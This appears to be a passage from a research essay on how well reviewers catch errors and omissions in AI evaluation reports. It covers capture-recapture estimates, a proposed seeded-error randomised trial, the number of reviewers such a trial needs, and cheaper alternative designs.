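Outside involvement also failed to prevent some misconfigured tests in 2026. When a developer and a partner run a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the settings. Someone who reviews only the finished report is unlikely to notice a mistake, because the report describes the test as the testers believe it ran.

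### Missing comparisons and other omissions

A reader can easily overlook a fact that a report leaves out. In 2024 Luca Righetti, who later helped write STREAM, examined OpenAI's tests of its model o1-preview in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence about laboratory skills. The final model scored 81% on one of them, ProtocolQA. OpenAI's report did not mention that experts with web access had scored about 79%, a figure Righetti found in the test creators' own work.

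OpenAI gave no expert score for the second test. The model fell well short of experts on the third, but it couldn't use the DNA software that experts use. Righetti argued that nobody could tell from these tests whether OpenAI's conclusion was right, but he did not show that it was wrong.

OpenAI has since published human scores for biology tests of later models, including o3 and gpt-oss. It has also become less reassuring about the risk. Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach its "High" level in biology. Those models were more capable than o1-preview, so this doesn't settle the 2024 argument.

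AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting part of it. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence.

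Litvak did not count false alarms, and used a language model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, checking only some of its decisions by hand. The numbers are therefore approximate, but they suggest that adding reviewers helps a lot at first, then stops helping when the remaining errors are ones that no reviewer thinks to look for.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Researchers can estimate how many errors two teams both missed by checking how much their findings overlap. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method, called capture-recapture, to a Danish study of migrating fish in 1896 and an estimate of waterfowl numbers in 1930. They point out that it works for any search by two or more people.

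Suppose a developer's staff find 12 errors in an evaluation report. Outsiders, working separately, find ten, and four errors are on both lists. The outsiders therefore found a third of the errors that insiders had found. If they also found a third of all the errors in the report, their ten errors imply a total of 30:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two teams found 18 different errors between them (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain.

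The estimate is very sensitive to the number of shared errors. With five in common it would be 24, and with three it would be 40. With none, the formula would require dividing by zero and give no estimate. People who use the method to inspect software therefore prefer more inspectors. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives a minimum of four.

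A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that an error one team has found is no easier for the other team to find than any other error. In reality, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. The counts of 12, ten and four could come from a report with twice as many errors:

| Type of error | Actual number | Insiders find | Outsiders find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
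| Hard to notice | 36 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Neither team thinks to look | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The formula still gives 30, half the true number. The easy errors supply three of the four matches, which makes the outsiders look more thorough than they are. Someone who knew which errors were easy could apply the formula to each type separately and get 8 and 36, but no calculation could recover the 16 errors that neither team would ever find. If a developer and its reviewers both overlook the same kind of error, as they might with a missing threat, capture-recapture will make their review look nearly complete.

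The estimate can also be too high. If insiders check the data and outsiders check the reasoning, their lists will overlap little even if each team does its part well. False alarms also raise the estimate. If three of the 12 errors insiders reported and two of the ten outsiders reported are false alarms, and none of these five was on both lists, removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 18 (9 × 8 / 4).

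Both teams must also have examined the same material, and neither can have influenced the other. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had two reviews. In one, AI agents examined the problems and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In the other, engineers judged 249 broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 problems that the filter had flagged, so the overlap between them can't show how many of the other 445 are broken.

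Despite these limits, developers could use capture-recapture with very little extra work. They would ask internal and external reviewers to submit dated lists of the errors they found before seeing each other's comments, then have someone match the items. The estimated total number of errors would be best treated as a rough minimum, provided that someone had removed the false alarms and the teams had looked for the same kinds of error.

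### A trial with seeded errors

A search of the literature found no randomised trial in which people reviewed AI evaluation reports. The closest study is the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, in which Barrett and colleagues had one document and no comparison group. A trial could work like this:

1. Researchers write several evaluation reports about invented models, along with the marking guides, test records and other documents a developer would have. Specialists check that everything is sound.
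2. The researchers make a copy of each report with ten seeded errors. Some errors make the model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, and some are omissions.
3. They recruit both employees of AI developers and people from outside organisations. In each group, they randomly choose half to receive training. They separately choose half to see the supporting documents as well as the report.
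4. Each reviewer gets one altered report and a sound report about a different model, without knowing which is which, and has the same amount of time for each.
5. Scorers who don't know a reviewer's group match the objections to the seeded errors. Specialists decide whether the remaining objections are real faults or false alarms.

The sound reports are needed to tell better reviewers from harsher ones, which the *BMJ* training trial could not do. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a similar design to test AI systems. Each system reviewed a clean copy of every paper and three altered copies, with errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy had only about four errors, to make it more like a real paper. Ten errors may make people suspicious, but a trial with fewer errors needs more reviewers.

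All reviewers should get the same instructions. *FLAWS* (2025), which describes a test of how well language models find errors, cites earlier work in which models found more flaws when told to look for errors than when told to review the paper. People may respond the same way, so a trained group given clearer instructions could appear to have learned more than it had.

Access to the supporting documents will help reviewers catch some errors, such as a wrong answer in the marking guide. The researchers could make access look very valuable by seeding mostly errors of that type, so they should choose the mix of error types in advance and report the results for each type separately.

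Nobody can randomly assign people to work for a developer, so the comparison between insiders and outsiders would be weaker than the other two. The trial also wouldn't show how often reviewers keep quiet about errors, because the company is invented and reviewers wouldn't depend on it for future contracts. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on that question.

### How many reviewers the trial would need

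Suppose untrained reviewers find 30% of the seeded errors, which is close to what *BMJ* reviewers managed, and training raises this to 40%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. If every chance to notice an error were independent of the others, each group would need this many chances:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

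The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With ten errors per report, 353 chances would take about 35 reviewers. But careful reviewers will find more errors than careless ones, so we learn less from ten chances for one person than from one chance each for ten people. With a correlation of 0.1 between chances for the same reviewer, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. We therefore need 353 × 1.9 / 10, or about 67 reviewers per group and 134 in total.

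Changing the assumptions changes the number a good deal:

| Errors per report | Share found without and with training | Correlation | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 40% | 0.1 | 67 |
| 10 | 30% and 40% | 0.2 | 99 |
| 4 | 30% and 40% | 0.1 | 115 |
| 20 | 30% and 40% | 0.1 | 51 |
| 10 | 30% and 50% | 0.1 | 17 |

Doubling the number of errors in each report reduces the number of reviewers needed by only about a quarter, and would make the report less realistic. Designing the trial to detect a larger effect reduces the number far more, but a trial with 17 people per group would probably miss an improvement as small as the one from the *BMJ*'s courses.

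The researchers assign training and access separately, so they can answer both questions with the same 134 people. About 33 would get both, 33 would get neither, and the rest would get only one. These groups are too small to show whether training helps more when reviewers can see the supporting documents.

The calculation also ignores differences between errors. If all 134 people read the same report, the result might depend on its ten particular errors. Using several reports would help, as would a statistical analysis that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used such an analysis in a test of AI reviewers on 145 seeded errors.

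### Finding enough reviewers

The trial probably couldn't recruit 134 well-qualified people. Nobody appears to have counted how many such people there are, but published reviews have used very small teams. Six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case, and OpenAI asked two organisations and one individual to review its methods for gpt-oss. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and can't promise to evaluate every notable model. A trial that took up most of the field's reviewers for a week would also delay real reviews.

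Employees of AI developers are easier to find in large numbers. Anthropic sends its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, though many have probably never tested a model. The researchers could also recruit virologists, security specialists and statisticians who have never reviewed an AI report. They could test a beginners' course on these recruits, but the results might not apply to professional evaluators, who have less to learn.

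Funding the trial is less of an obstacle. If each reviewer spent three days on it, the total would be 402 working days, or a little under two years of one person's time.

### Cheaper designs

To test the effect of access to supporting documents, each reviewer could review one report with the documents and a different report without them. The researchers would randomise the order and which report came with documents. Differences in skill between reviewers would then largely cancel out, because each reviewer would be compared with themselves. On the same assumptions as before, about 32 reviewers would be enough instead of 134, though each would have to read two altered reports.

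This doesn't work for training, because people can't forget a course before the second report. The researchers could instead test everyone before the course and use the first score to adjust the second. They would still need an untrained group, since the untrained *BMJ* reviewers also improved with time.

Researchers could also use AI reviewers to weed out the most obvious planted errors before the trial takes up any specialist's time. Litvak found that the first set of planted errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. A language model can check a draft report for well under a dollar. Researchers would still need a small pilot with people, who may find different errors hard.

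Developers could even seed errors in real reviews. A senior employee would add three errors to the reviewers' copy of a report, keep a sealed list of them, and reveal it as soon as the reviewers had submitted their comments. If reviewers found 12 of the 30 errors seeded across ten reviews, the detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 58%. That would show whether the company's reviewers catch most errors or only a few, but it wouldn't be precise enough to compare two training courses.

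A planted error might survive into the version that executives use for a release decision. The company could reduce this risk by planting errors only in the reviewers' copies and having a second person confirm that the final report contains none of them. It would also need to tell outside reviewers in advance that it sometimes plants errors. Reviewers who know this may read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured detection rate too high but would not harm the real report.
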